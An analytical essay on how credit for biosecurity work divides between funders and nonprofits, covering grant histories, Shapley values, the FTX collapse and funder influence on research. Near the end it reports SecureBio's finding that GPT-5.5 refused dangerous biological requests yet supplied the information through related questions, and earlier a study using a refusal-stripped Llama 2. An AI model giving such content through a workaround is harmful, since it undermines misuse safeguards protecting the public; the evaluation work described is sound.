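The Johns Hopkins centre's 2017 working definition covers events in which a biological agent could cause a sudden, extraordinary and widespread disaster that governments and the private sector couldn't control even by working together. The agent could emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or be released in a deliberate attack. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths.

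Open Philanthropy funded the centre's initiative on catastrophic risks earlier in the year that this definition came out, and very likely paid for the work on the definition. This fits well with the case for crediting funders, since Open Philanthropy had complained of a gap and paid a nonprofit that soon produced something to fill it.

Open Philanthropy didn't invent the underlying concept, however. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković had edited a book called *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. The centre doesn't seem to have simply copied its funder's idea either. Its definition included events that wouldn't threaten civilisation as a whole, although Open Philanthropy cared most about events that would. The funder probably originated the project, and the centre's staff decided what the term should mean.

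The term then spread through grants. Open Philanthropy still wrote "global catastrophic risks", without "biological", in its account of the October 2017 grant to NTI. By November 2018 the full phrase was in the title of another grant, "Projects to Reduce Global Catastrophic Biological Risks", which Good Ventures also lists. NTI repeated the phrase in its headline announcing the grant. According to Good Ventures, the title of the December 2021 grant also included it, and Ruhl used it as the title of his 2023 guide for philanthropists.

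Grant titles mostly show how funders describe the work. NTI's headline is slightly better evidence that a recipient had adopted the term, but NTI was thanking the funder at the time. The term doesn't appear in the 2020 report on DNA screening or in NTI's announcement of IBBIS, although both warn of catastrophic events. NTI may have used the funder's vocabulary with funders and plainer language with governments and companies. These are only a handful of documents, but they suggest that a funder and a recipient can use the same term without having the same priorities.

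### Funders' published priorities

In these three cases, funders said little in public about exactly which tool or test they wanted. By 2026 they were more specific. Coefficient Giving's call for biosecurity proposals, which closed on 11 May 2026, asked for short outlines of up to 500 words from new and existing applicants. Its main interests in AI and biology were:

- AI evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action" if a model reaches a dangerous result.
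- Safeguards that detect or deter misuse, together with attempts to break them, so that they continue to work as AI models get better at writing code.

The call also gave examples of projects Coefficient Giving might fund. One was a "rule-in" evaluation, which would look for positive evidence that a model can help experts create new and dangerous pathogens, unlike a test that can only reassure people when a model fails it. Another was an organisation that would regularly check whether a well-resourced group could get around AI companies' safeguards. Others included using AI to find and fix weaknesses in DNA screening, and measuring how quickly models that anyone can download are catching up with the best ones.

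Coefficient Giving called these examples hypothetical and said it was open to other ideas, but expected proposals outside its priorities to be less likely to succeed. It might also help selected applicants "refine or adjust their proposals". For field-building, it suggested a programme to match co-founders for high-priority biosecurity projects. If someone used such a programme to start the organisation that tests companies' safeguards, Coefficient Giving would have a strong claim to have originated it. This call comes closer to what Karnofsky had earlier advised against, which was paying people to carry out plans that the funder likes.

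But the funder may have got some of these ideas from the field. Coefficient Giving modeled its proposed evaluation of how much AI helps experts on recent studies of beginners, and Active Site had already run a trial with beginners. In a review published in February 2026, about three months before the call closed, Mueller and Donoughe also named helping "super-experts" as the hardest thing they hoped to understand better. SecureBio and Coefficient Giving already knew each other well, so either could have influenced the other, or both could have heard the idea elsewhere.

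The relationship is even more circular in DNA screening. In 2026, the Institute for Progress and Sentinel Bio published a strategy for the field. IBBIS cites it in an appeal on Manifund to persuade other donors to fund its sequence consortium, which Sentinel Bio already funds. IBBIS says the strategy makes standards for checking sequences and customers a top priority and names the consortium as a key organisation working on them.

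IBBIS also cites the strategy when it asks for money to get more companies to use the screening tool. Part of the argument is that companies deter attackers by screening even where the law doesn't require it, because an attacker then can't safely assume that any particular supplier will fail to check an order. IBBIS adds a target of more than 80% of companies doing high-quality screening by 2030, and supports it with modelling that Sentinel Bio funded.

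The strategy is a less independent endorsement of IBBIS than a donor reading these appeals might assume, because Sentinel Bio, one of the strategy's two publishers, had already chosen to fund the consortium. Sentinel Bio may have had good reasons for doing so, but its published opinion and its grants reflect much the same judgement.

Sentinel Bio may not have given IBBIS the idea of working on standards, though. For a fuller version of its case, IBBIS refers donors to a 2025 paper by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, two of the consortium's moderators. If Sentinel Bio's strategy drew on that paper, the idea went from IBBIS to Sentinel Bio, and then back to IBBIS as a reason for other funders to give. Sentinel Bio would still have affected the field by deciding which existing ideas to call top priorities.

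### Why order in time is weak evidence

Nonprofits decide what to propose partly based on who might fund it, so a funder may have influenced a plan before the nonprofit publishes it. For example, Yassif commented on NTI's notes for proposed projects before Open Philanthropy awarded NTI its 2017 grant.

Publishing an idea before getting a grant may be only weak evidence that the idea was the nonprofit's own. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a nonprofit publishes first in 80% of cases where the idea is its own and in 60% of cases where it designed the idea to suit a funder. If the two explanations seem equally likely at the start, learning that publication came first raises the chance that the idea was the nonprofit's own from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%. The increase would be larger if nonprofits rarely published ideas designed for funders before getting a grant, but in a small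 field with well-known funders, they probably do so quite often.

The opposite order, with the grant before the idea, can also mislead. General support pays salaries, so nearly everything a recipient thinks of during the grant will come after the money. If NTI's staff had the idea for the screening tool in 2019, while Open Philanthropy was paying some of them, that wouldn't make Open Philanthropy the source of the idea, because a grant meant to let staff develop their own projects would be expected to lead to ideas like this.

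Grant records also omit the ideas that nobody funded. A nonprofit might suggest five projects and receive money for the one closest to the funder's interests. The dates would show that the idea came from the nonprofit, but the funder would still have decided which of the five went ahead.

How a nonprofit spends its unrestricted money is often more informative. IBBIS worked on its screening tool for more than two years without a grant specifically for it, though it could have spent more of its unrestricted money on standards or policy. Founders Pledge had reason to expect this work, so IBBIS's choice wasn't fully independent of its funder. But IBBIS kept working on the tool after later grants had mostly paid for other things, which suggests that its staff wanted the tool for their own reasons.

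## What would have happened without the money, and how credit divides

A nonprofit may have an idea before anyone funds it but be unable to carry it out without a particular grant. How much credit the funder deserves then depends on whether someone else would have paid. Estimating that credit requires a rule for dividing it among parties who needed one another, and evidence of what happens to nonprofits when they lose a funder.

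### The but-for test

Under the simplest rule, which lawyers call the but-for test, a party gets credit for the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. This rule is also the closest to what "originating actor" means here.

Suppose a safeguard needs a nonprofit to build it and at least one of two funders, A and B, to pay for it. Either funder would willingly pay the whole cost, and the finished safeguard has a value of 1. Without the nonprofit there would be no safeguard, so the nonprofit's credit is 1. Without A, B would pay, so A's credit is 0, and B's is 0 for the same reason.

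If B had never existed, A's credit would be 1 instead of 0, even though A would have done nothing differently. The nonprofit's credit would still be 1, so together they would get 2 for a safeguard worth 1. If an AI developer also had to adopt the safeguard before it did any good, the developer would get 1 as well, bringing the total to 3.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with a similar problem in elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, so under the but-for test nobody caused the victory. They instead define a voter's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before that voter's became decisive. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 election every winning vote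 is decisive, so k is 0 and each winning voter's responsibility is 1.

If A and B both pay, and either payment would have been enough, A becomes decisive after one change, B dropping out. A and B therefore each have a responsibility of 1/2, and the nonprofit has 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) compares this approach with a legal one called the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. Both funders pass that test too, because either one together with the nonprofit would have been enough.

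More often, one funder pays when another would have paid instead. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's responsibility is 0, because his rock never hit the bottle. Suzy's is either 1/2 or 1, depending on whether it is reasonable to imagine Billy's perfectly aimed throw missing. By the same reasoning, a funder that was only ready to pay gets no credit and the funder that paid gets at least half, which matches how people ordinarily talk about credit.

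A grantmaker usually doesn't know whether anyone else would have paid. Chockler and Halpern handle this uncertainty by averaging a person's responsibility over the situations the person considered possible beforehand. They call the result the degree of blame, but it works equally well for credit. A funder that thought there was an even chance of being the only one willing to pay would get the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4.

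### The Shapley value

Neither of these measures divides a fixed total. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised, does. Imagine the parties joining a project one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much value each one adds on arrival. A party's share is its average over all the orders:

share of party i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

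Here n is the number of parties, S is the group that joined before i, and v is the value a group can produce on its own. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) lists the properties that single out this rule: the shares add up to the whole, equivalent parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and credit for two separate steps can be added.

With a nonprofit and two willing funders there are six orders:

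| Order of joining | Who completes the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Nonprofit, A, B | A |
| Nonprofit, B, A | B |
| A, nonprofit, B | Nonprofit |
| B, nonprofit, A | Nonprofit |
| A, B, nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| B, A, nonprofit | Nonprofit |

The nonprofit completes the safeguard in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each funder completes it in one, so each funder's share is 1/6. With only one funder there are two orders, and the nonprofit and the funder each complete the safeguard in one of them, so each gets 1/2.

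If a developer must also adopt the safeguard, the four parties can join in 24 orders. A completes the safeguard only if the nonprofit and the developer have both joined and B hasn't, which happens in two of the 24. A and B therefore get 1/12 each, and the nonprofit and the developer split the rest, at 5/12 each. If there is only one funder, all three parties are necessary and get 1/3 each.

The table below compares the measures. For the degree of responsibility, it assumes that both funders paid.

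| Case | Party | But-for | Degree of responsibility | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two funders | Nonprofit | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| | Each funder | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| One funder | Nonprofit | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| | Funder | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Two funders and a developer | Nonprofit | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |
| | Developer | 1 | 1 | 5/12 |
| | Each funder | 0 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| One funder and a developer | Each party | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

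### Why fewer funders means more credit for each

A funder gets more credit on all three measures when there is no second funder. Its Shapley share triples, from 1/6 to 1/2, or quadruples if a developer is also needed. This supports part of the case for crediting funders, since Open Philanthropy probably supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for catastrophic biological risk in early 2024.

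A funder's share of the credit depends on how many funders would have paid for the particular project. With one nonprofit and n interchangeable funders, each funder's share is 1/(n(n + 1)), or 1/12 with three funders and 1/30 with five. If there is a chance p that a second funder would have paid, the actual funder's expected share is 1/2 − p/3, which is 1/3 when p is 1/2.

Sempere does the same calculation for a job that several people could do, with the employer in the nonprofit's place and the applicants in the funders'. With two applicants, the employer gets two-thirds of the credit. His figures for seven applicants (85.71% for the employer and 2.38% for each applicant) are slightly wrong. They add up to more than 100%, and are the correct shares for six applicants.

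Even a sole funder gets no more credit than the nonprofit, so concentrated funding alone can't make the funder *the* originating actor. The funder would get more credit than the nonprofit only if the nonprofit were replaceable. If one funder could choose between two equally capable nonprofits, the funder would get 2/3 of the credit and each nonprofit 1/6. In January 2024, SecureBio's staff could name only two groups with projects like their AI testing, which suggests that capable evaluators were about as scarce as funders.

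None of the measures distinguishes having the idea from paying for it, as long as both were necessary. Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions leave out people's intentions. The Shapley value can also give credit to a party that did nothing. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity pays $1 million for malaria nets, and the British aid department would have paid $500,000 if the charity hadn't. The department has no other use for its money and spends none of it, but it still gets $250,000 of the credit, which comes out of the charity's share. This is sensible as a measure of how replaceable the charity was, but few people would think the department deserved thanks.

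The shares also depend on how one counts the parties. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates three million people, and a small nonprofit whose reminders bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one party, the nonprofit's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If the state counts as ten agencies, all necessary, the nonprofit's share for the same work drops to about 45,000.

Biosecurity has the same difficulty. Suppose no other funder would have paid for a nonprofit's safeguard. If Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures count as one funder, they get half the credit. If they count separately, as grantmaker and donor, and both were necessary, they get a third each, or two-thirds together. Listing more of the people who handled the money shifts credit towards the funders, while listing NTI and IBBIS separately shifts it towards the nonprofits.

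### The argument about double counting

Donors in effective altruism have argued about these measures for years, mostly because nonprofits use claims about their impact to raise money. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey Savoie (2018) gave the example of a person who donates $1,000 after coming across four organisations that promote effective giving. If each organisation had spent $500 on reaching people like this donor, each could report raising $2 for every $1 spent, even though together they would have spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

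Savoie helped run Charity Science, one of the organisations he was criticising. He noted that it could claim full credit for Fortify Health, a new charity it had supported, and that the founders and early donors could too. He asked organisations to publish how they calculate their impact and to agree on a common method, but said the real solution would be independent analysis, though this would be hard to do well. The same problem could arise with IBBIS, since NTI, Founders Pledge and the donors Founders Pledge advised might each truthfully say that IBBIS wouldn't exist without them.

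Sempere proposed the Shapley value as a remedy the following year. His main practical argument is that donors who each maximise their own but-for impact can do worse as a group. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They could jointly fund a project worth 15 units of good, or separately fund two projects worth 10 units each. If each can claim all 15 units for the joint project, both will prefer it to a separate project worth 10, and the world will get 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley shares, each would be credited with only 7.5 units for the joint project and would prefer to fund a separate one.

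Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, went further and called the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" approach when people cooperate, though many people have disputed this.

One objection is that Alice is wrong about what would have happened. If she pulled out of the joint project, Bob would presumably fund his own project rather than waste his money. A careful but-for calculation that includes this gives the right answer without a new formula.

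Another response is that nobody has to add the credits up. In a reply to Savoie, one commenter argued that asking what would have happened without a charity, and then without its donor, compares the real world with two different imaginary ones. Both answers can be the full $1 million even though the charity and the donor together moved only $1 million, and the error comes from adding them. The commenter also pointed out that dividing credit can mislead. If 100 groups campaign for a policy and any 50 would have been enough, supporting one more achieved nothing, but each group still gets a hundredth of the credit.

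The most serious objection to Shapley shares is that they can mislead donors who are deciding what to fund next. Suppose a donor can back either a screening project worth 100, which another funder is certain to pay for otherwise, or an evaluation worth 30 that nobody else will fund. The donor's Shapley share is about 17 for the screening project and 15 for the evaluation. If the donor chooses the screening project because its share is larger, the evaluation never happens, even though both projects would have gone ahead had the donor funded the evaluation. Treating the other funder's commitment as fixed would avoid this mistake, but the donor's share of the screening project would then be zero, the same result as the but-for test.

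So the but-for test is better for deciding where the next grant should go. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit for something that has already happened, provided everyone agrees on who the parties were.

Some replies to Savoie were more practical. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, said it rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a change of plan, and usually treated its effect as making something happen half a year to four years sooner. Another commenter said Founders Pledge had asked policy groups what share of the credit they deserved, and got answers such as 40%, which the commenter found hard to interpret. The commenter said it worked better to ask when the policy would have changed without the group's campaign. That question suits biosecurity too, because a delay is easier to picture than a share of credit. For example, IBBIS's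 budgets imply that more money would bring its sequence standards forward by about half a year.

Sempere also applied the Shapley value to Open Philanthropy, using invented numbers. In his model there are 500 possible projects a year. Open Philanthropy can pay for 250 of them, and ten smaller foundations can pay for 20 each. If each project is worth 1% less than the one ranked above it, Open Philanthropy gets 7.89% of the credit. If value falls much faster, with the second-best project worth a quarter as much as the best and the third-best a ninth as much, Open Philanthropy gets 0.86%. If Open Philanthropy is the only funder and can pay for 450 projects, it gets 50% in both cases.

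Open Philanthropy's share is so small in the 0.86% case because nearly all the value lies in a few projects that any of the eleven funders could have afforded. This assumes that the smaller foundations would recognise the best projects and pay for them. Funders do sometimes disappear, and what happens afterwards gives some evidence of whether others would step in.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

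The FTX Future Fund was a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Slashdot's *Crypto company's collapse strands scientists* quotes a *Science* article reporting that the fund launched in February 2022 and had awarded 262 grants and investments worth $132 million by the end of June, though it was unclear how much had reached the recipients. On 10 November, as FTX was failing, five of the fund's senior staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Its biosecurity recipients included 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness group that had received $375,000 from the fund and the related FTX Foundation.

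Philanthropic money does not seem easy to replace. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, the funder best placed to step in, paused most new commitments in biosecurity, AI risk and effective altruism community-building, though it kept its existing promises and made exceptions for urgent cases. It expected to fund a smaller proportion of projects because more would be competing for its money. Its own resources had also shrunk, partly because Meta's share price had fallen.

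Open Philanthropy then invited applications from Future Fund grantees who had lost money or wanted to return it. It said it would judge them by the same standard as other applications, with some allowance for the benefits of continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction. Five months later, someone asked beneath the announcement how much the programme had granted, and got no answer there. Open Philanthropy later reported spending $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, but it listed its support for organisations separately, among its other grants.

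To end the pause, Open Philanthropy had to decide what it could afford. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* describes how staff estimated the annual spending that would use up the available money in 20 to 50 years. They then sorted a ranked list of grants into tiers to see how far down the budget would reach. A process like this protects the strongest projects and drops those near the cut-off, so the best former FTX grantees had a good chance of finding new money, while the marginal ones had a much lower chance. Sempere's model produces roughly the same result.

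The organisations that are easiest to follow did well. Open Philanthropy has funded at least two former Future Fund grantees in biosecurity: SecureBio and the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank that received $6.53 million. Open Philanthropy seems to have agreed to its first known grant to SecureBio in the month FTX collapsed. Its investigations usually take at least a month, so staff had probably started this one before anyone knew FTX was in trouble, which makes it less likely that the grant was a rescue. SecureBio kept raising money after losing the Future Fund, with several other funders in 2023, and its AI testing grew in the years that followed.

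But the grantees that survived are the easiest to find, because they keep appearing in lists of grants. A project that closed in early 2023, or never began, would have left hardly any record. Reuters reported in April 2023 that some academics still hadn't received the money the Future Fund had promised them, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, though that report wasn't specifically about biosecurity. A proper test would need a list of every biosecurity grantee, what each was still owed in November 2022, and what each was doing two years later. Nobody seems to have published such a list.

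The rescue of a grantee also doesn't show that the field recovered the money it lost. Open Philanthropy had a limited budget, so funding a former FTX grantee left less for other projects. When other donors offered to help, Open Philanthropy said that anyone who contributed to its rescue effort would be "effectively funging us", meaning that their money would replace money Open Philanthropy would otherwise have spent. The loss from FTX's collapse therefore fell partly on projects with no connection to FTX.

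The collapse also shows how odd measures of credit can be. In October 2022, a nonprofit might have had only two willing funders, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund. Open Philanthropy's Shapley share for funding it would have been 1/6. A month later, with the Future Fund gone, Open Philanthropy's share for the same grant would have been 1/2. The increase makes sense if credit measures how much a funder was needed, but the share doesn't measure how good the funder's judgement was.

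FTX's collapse can't show what would happen if Open Philanthropy withdrew. The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so few groups had depended on it for long, and a larger, more established funder remained. A nonprofit that lost Open Philanthropy's support in 2023 would have had a much harder time finding a replacement of the same size.

### After the Sloan Foundation left

The end of the Sloan Foundation's biosecurity programme in 2010 comes closer to that situation. Sloan had been one of the main funders of the Johns Hopkins centre, which then went about six years without a known major philanthropic funder dedicated to biosecurity. Coefficient Giving dates the start of its biosecurity work to about 2015, and Open Philanthropy's first large grant to the centre came in January 2017.

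The centre survived on government grants and contracts and on money from UPMC, the hospital group it then belonged to. This is fairly good evidence that an established centre can exist without a large philanthropic funder. It is weaker evidence about a newer group like IBBIS, which has no university or hospital behind it. The centre was also lucky in its timing. According to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the US government was not organised to deal with biosecurity when the programme began. By 2010 federal spending on biodefence had grown enormously, so the centre had another source of money.

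The centre's survival didn't mean that the same work continued. Open Philanthropy's complaints about these years, including the centre's weaker influence and the neglect of global catastrophic risks, suggest that losing Sloan's funding did real harm. But Open Philanthropy was explaining why its own grant was needed, so it had reason to emphasise these problems. Fading official interest would probably have reduced the centre's influence even if Sloan had kept funding it.

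Ready.gov, another project that Sloan paid to develop, now belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and is still running. Once a government takes over a project and pays for it, the original donor can leave without much harm. DNA screening hasn't reached that stage, because IBBIS still relies on donors to maintain its free tool.

Sloan's exit and FTX's both suggest that established organisations are fairly good at replacing a lost funder, and that the larger effect is on which work gets done and how soon. But both exits came before the current wave of work on AI and biology, which has had few philanthropic funders outside effective altruism. IBBIS may soon provide a more relevant test, because its sequence consortium has secured funding only until the end of 2026. It has published what it expects to finish under each of three budgets, so outsiders can compare those forecasts with what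 happens.

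## Whether funders influenced what was concluded

None of the critics discussed below has shown that a funder told a biosecurity grantee what to conclude. There is better evidence that funders chose people who already shared their worries. There is also some testimony, mostly from a neighbouring field, that researchers feared losing funding if they spoke out. AI developers pose a further problem, because an evaluator needs their permission to test an unreleased model.

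Whether funders influenced a conclusion affects who should be credited with it. A funder that dictated a conclusion would be its real author, while one that picked a researcher for the views she already held would only have made those views more prominent.

### Instruction, selection and self-censorship

Funders can affect conclusions by telling grantees what to find or recommend, or by choosing grantees who already agree with them. Grantees can also censor themselves, dropping or softening a finding because they fear the funder's reaction, whether or not the funder would object.

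| Form of influence | What would reveal it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Emails, grant terms or edited drafts in which the funder asks for a conclusion | Grantees who publish results the funder didn't want |
| Selection | A comparison of successful and rejected applicants' views before they applied | Grants to people known to disagree |
| Self-censorship | Abandoned drafts, or private opinions that differ from published ones | Open criticism of the funder by people who still need its money |

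Most evidence of whether funders influenced a conclusion is private. Outsiders usually see only that funded people agree with their funder, which could also happen because both read the same evidence and found it convincing.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the story in Fortune and described Open Philanthropy as tied to OpenAI and Anthropic. In December Politico reported on RAND, which had received large gifts from Open Philanthropy and had helped with Executive Order 14110.

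The most detailed summary of the RAND dispute comes from an opponent of the order, Senator Ted Cruz. In a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny, released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, wrote that days before President Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that RAND's help was more substantial and included written drafts, especially for the section on safety testing and reporting.

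DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday as saying that RAND exists to research important subjects and share the results. RAND's role in drafting the order is not suspicious in itself, since governments ask think tanks for advice.

Cruz also pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress on 19 September 2023, about six weeks before Biden signed it. This is decent evidence that RAND influenced the order, or at least that the White House agreed with RAND. But the accusation against Open Philanthropy also depends on whether Open Philanthropy influenced RAND, and the testimony is not evidence either way.

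The grant descriptions suggest that Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the grants. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a gift for him to spend at his discretion, and he used it for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Open Philanthropy later made a larger gift on the same terms, and he gave part of it to RAND's graduate school and a new centre for research on China. A funder trying to buy particular paragraphs of an executive order would probably not have given him that freedom.

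These terms are quite consistent with a funder selecting people whose views it shares, though. Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's earlier work on technology and security, including his time in the White House. It very likely trusted him with unrestricted money because it expected to agree with much of what he did.

Cruz's letter is weaker on the donor's motives. He called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", but its money came mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He made the charge as part of a partisan complaint about censorship. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to identify staff whom other organisations had paid, and a full answer would be better evidence than anything in the letter.

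In other letters that year, Cruz objected to agencies borrowing staff from outside organisations and argued that these fellows might be serving their organisations' funders. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* quotes him but cautions that two officials' ties to a think tank don't show that the think tank or its donors dictated their opinions. That caution is fair, but funders could also have influence without dictating opinions, through the selection of people who already hold views they favour.

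### The 2023 papers on open models

A more technical criticism came in late 2023 from a blogger who writes as 1a3orn. It concerned a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. The paper argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly, in a form that anyone can download and modify. 1a3orn checked the paper's citations on biological risk to see what evidence they relied on.

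The blogger required good evidence to show that a model offers information people can't easily get elsewhere, such as from a textbook or search engine, and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If nearly all the difficulty lies in laboratory work or getting materials, a better-informed attacker is only slightly closer to succeeding.

1a3orn concluded that none of the cited work met these conditions. Anthropic based its warnings on tests whose data it hadn't published. In the most frequently cited experiment, whose authors included two people at SecureBio, students without scientific training asked several chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. No group attempted the same task with only a search engine, so the experiment couldn't show what the chatbots had added.

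A second SecureBio paper appeared while 1a3orn was writing. Its participants had some education in biology and used Meta's open model Llama 2, including a version that the researchers had trained not to refuse. They found several, but not all, of the steps needed to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Again, there was no comparison group that used only the internet.

Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several other organisations in this chain of citations. 1a3orn suggested that the funder either had honestly wanted to know the answer and overlooked the missing control groups, or had "got what they paid for", meaning footnotes for a policy it already favoured.

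An author of the second paper agreed that a comparison with Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had discussed one and decided against it. The author also accepted that the paper didn't show that existing open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. But the author stood by the warning about future models, arguing that a good model acts as a cheap expert tutor and can explain experimental design in addition to repeating facts.

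One reader pointed out that a footnote in the policy paper disclaimed any view that existing models were too risky, and one of its authors called the criticism of the biological literature valid. A SecureBio employee added that people in this field often have evidence they think is too dangerous to publish. 1a3orn answered that anyone who wants new laws based on secret evidence has to be especially careful with the evidence they do publish. I agree, and this makes the missing control group harder to excuse, because the researchers could have reported how the two groups compared without giving an attacker anything useful.

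The funding pattern is much weaker evidence than the missing controls. Effective altruist funders paid for nearly all the philanthropic work on AI and biology that anyone could find in early 2024, so most papers on the subject, good or bad, would be linked to them. Open Philanthropy also probably didn't have chatbot studies in mind when it made its first known grant to SecureBio.

One person who replied had worked for eighteen months at a research organisation that Open Philanthropy funded, and could recall only one project that had come from the funder, a set of case studies on standards that Karnofsky wanted. Others noted that Open Philanthropy had also funded the sceptical side. It had supported the Oxford institute that housed a researcher whom 1a3orn cited as a sceptic, and by one commenter's account it had funded research arguing that AI is not an important contributor to biological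 risk.

These replies are evidence against the ideas that the funder told grantees what to conclude and that it backed only believers. They don't address 1a3orn's best point, that an experiment with no control group can produce an alarming or unclear result but not a reassuring one. A funder that keeps paying for such experiments will get a one-sided literature without asking for it. To check for this, a reviewer would sort studies of AI and biology by whether their design allowed a reassuring answer, then compare the ones Open Philanthropy funded with the rest.

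Later findings on the funded claims have been mixed. Active Site's 2025 trial included an internet-only comparison group, which the earlier papers lacked, and beginners with AI models did no better than that group on the trial's main measure. Those models were about two years newer than the ones in the 2023 papers, so the older models probably gave beginners little practical help in the laboratory. Anyone who cited the papers as evidence of an existing danger overstated the case.

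The prediction that models would come to match expert tutors has held up better. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 outscored nearly every human expert on all four of its question-and-answer tests. But SecureBio wrote those tests, and they don't meet 1a3orn's second condition because they measure knowledge. The 2023 papers were also mainly about open models, and GPT-5.5 isn't one. Mueller and Donoughe plan to spend much of 2026 studying how benchmark scores translate into real risk.

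### Cremer and Kemp on fear of funders

In 2021 Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of research on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), arguing that the field lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer later said that the paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp had chosen because they were likely to disagree.

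Many reviewers helped improve Cremer and Kemp's argument. But others, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend important funders. They told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost people their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some readers who agreed with the paper asked not to be named.

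This is direct testimony about pressure to self-censor, though the pressure came from colleagues and no funder is known to have threatened anyone. Cremer said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified. But a researcher who believes that criticism will lose her a grant has the same reason to keep quiet whether or not she is right.

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, replied that he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help fund detailed criticism of the movement's ideas. Cremer had proposed bigger changes, including breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistleblowers and making each organisation less reliant on technology billionaires. She later said she had failed to get any of her suggestions adopted, although the movement had run an essay competition for its critics.

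One commenter, who had published his own critique of GiveWell, disagreed with Cremer's description. He thought effective altruists were unusually open to criticism and asked for other examples of critics who had suffered. Cremer's supporters replied that nobody can cite work that people were too afraid to publish. That is true, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence. An anonymous survey asking biosecurity grantees whether they had ever dropped or softened a finding would be more useful than further argument about one paper.

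Cremer and Kemp were writing about existential risk in general, so their experience is only indirect evidence about biosecurity. The two fields share a major funder, Open Philanthropy, and a researcher in either field who offends it has few other funders to turn to. But the Johns Hopkins centre has a large government award, so it could presumably risk annoying Open Philanthropy more easily than a small nonprofit.

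Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, give some reason to think that shared views came before most of the money. They trace the outlook of people working on extreme AI risk largely to two research institutes older than Open Philanthropy, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They also attribute the criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" partly to the culture that grew up around one of these institutes. If that applies to the people working on AI and biology, funders probably strengthened an existing consensus by choosing whom to support.

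### SecureBio and the OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 grant to SecureBio is the best-documented case involving developer money, because Jeff Kaufman, who leads its Detection division, has described how the grant came about. In May 2025 he met Yo Shavit, who then worked on national security policy at OpenAI. When Kaufman told his team about the conversation, their main response was that OpenAI could start by not making models that might help an attacker.

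Shavit introduced Kaufman to Wojciech Zaremba. Shavit and Zaremba later moved from the company to the foundation, where the talks continued. The relationship therefore began with the company, although the foundation made the grant.

SecureBio has several rules to protect its AI team's judgement:

- The AI and Detection divisions have separate leadership, budgets and deliverables.
- The grant can pay only for Detection, and it puts no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may research, publish or say.
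- The AI team's policy is to evaluate models solely on their merits. It has published its principles and a conflict-of-interest policy.

Kaufman adds that nobody in Detection reviews the AI team's evaluations before they come out. He says the foundation required the grant to be restricted to Detection and asked to check that SecureBio's policies were strong enough.

The rules protect the AI team well against being told what to conclude, but less well against self-censorship, because the team still knows that a large part of the organisation depends on money linked to OpenAI.

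The main evidence that the rules work is the AI team's assessment of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Kaufman's talks with the foundation had gone on for months and looked promising, but he still had no answer. The AI team's leaders knew this and published a critical assessment anyway. Kaufman says its most serious finding was that on several benchmarks the model seemed to refuse a dangerous request, then supplied the information by answering a closely related question. He wrote that the safeguards were "illusory" on those benchmarks.

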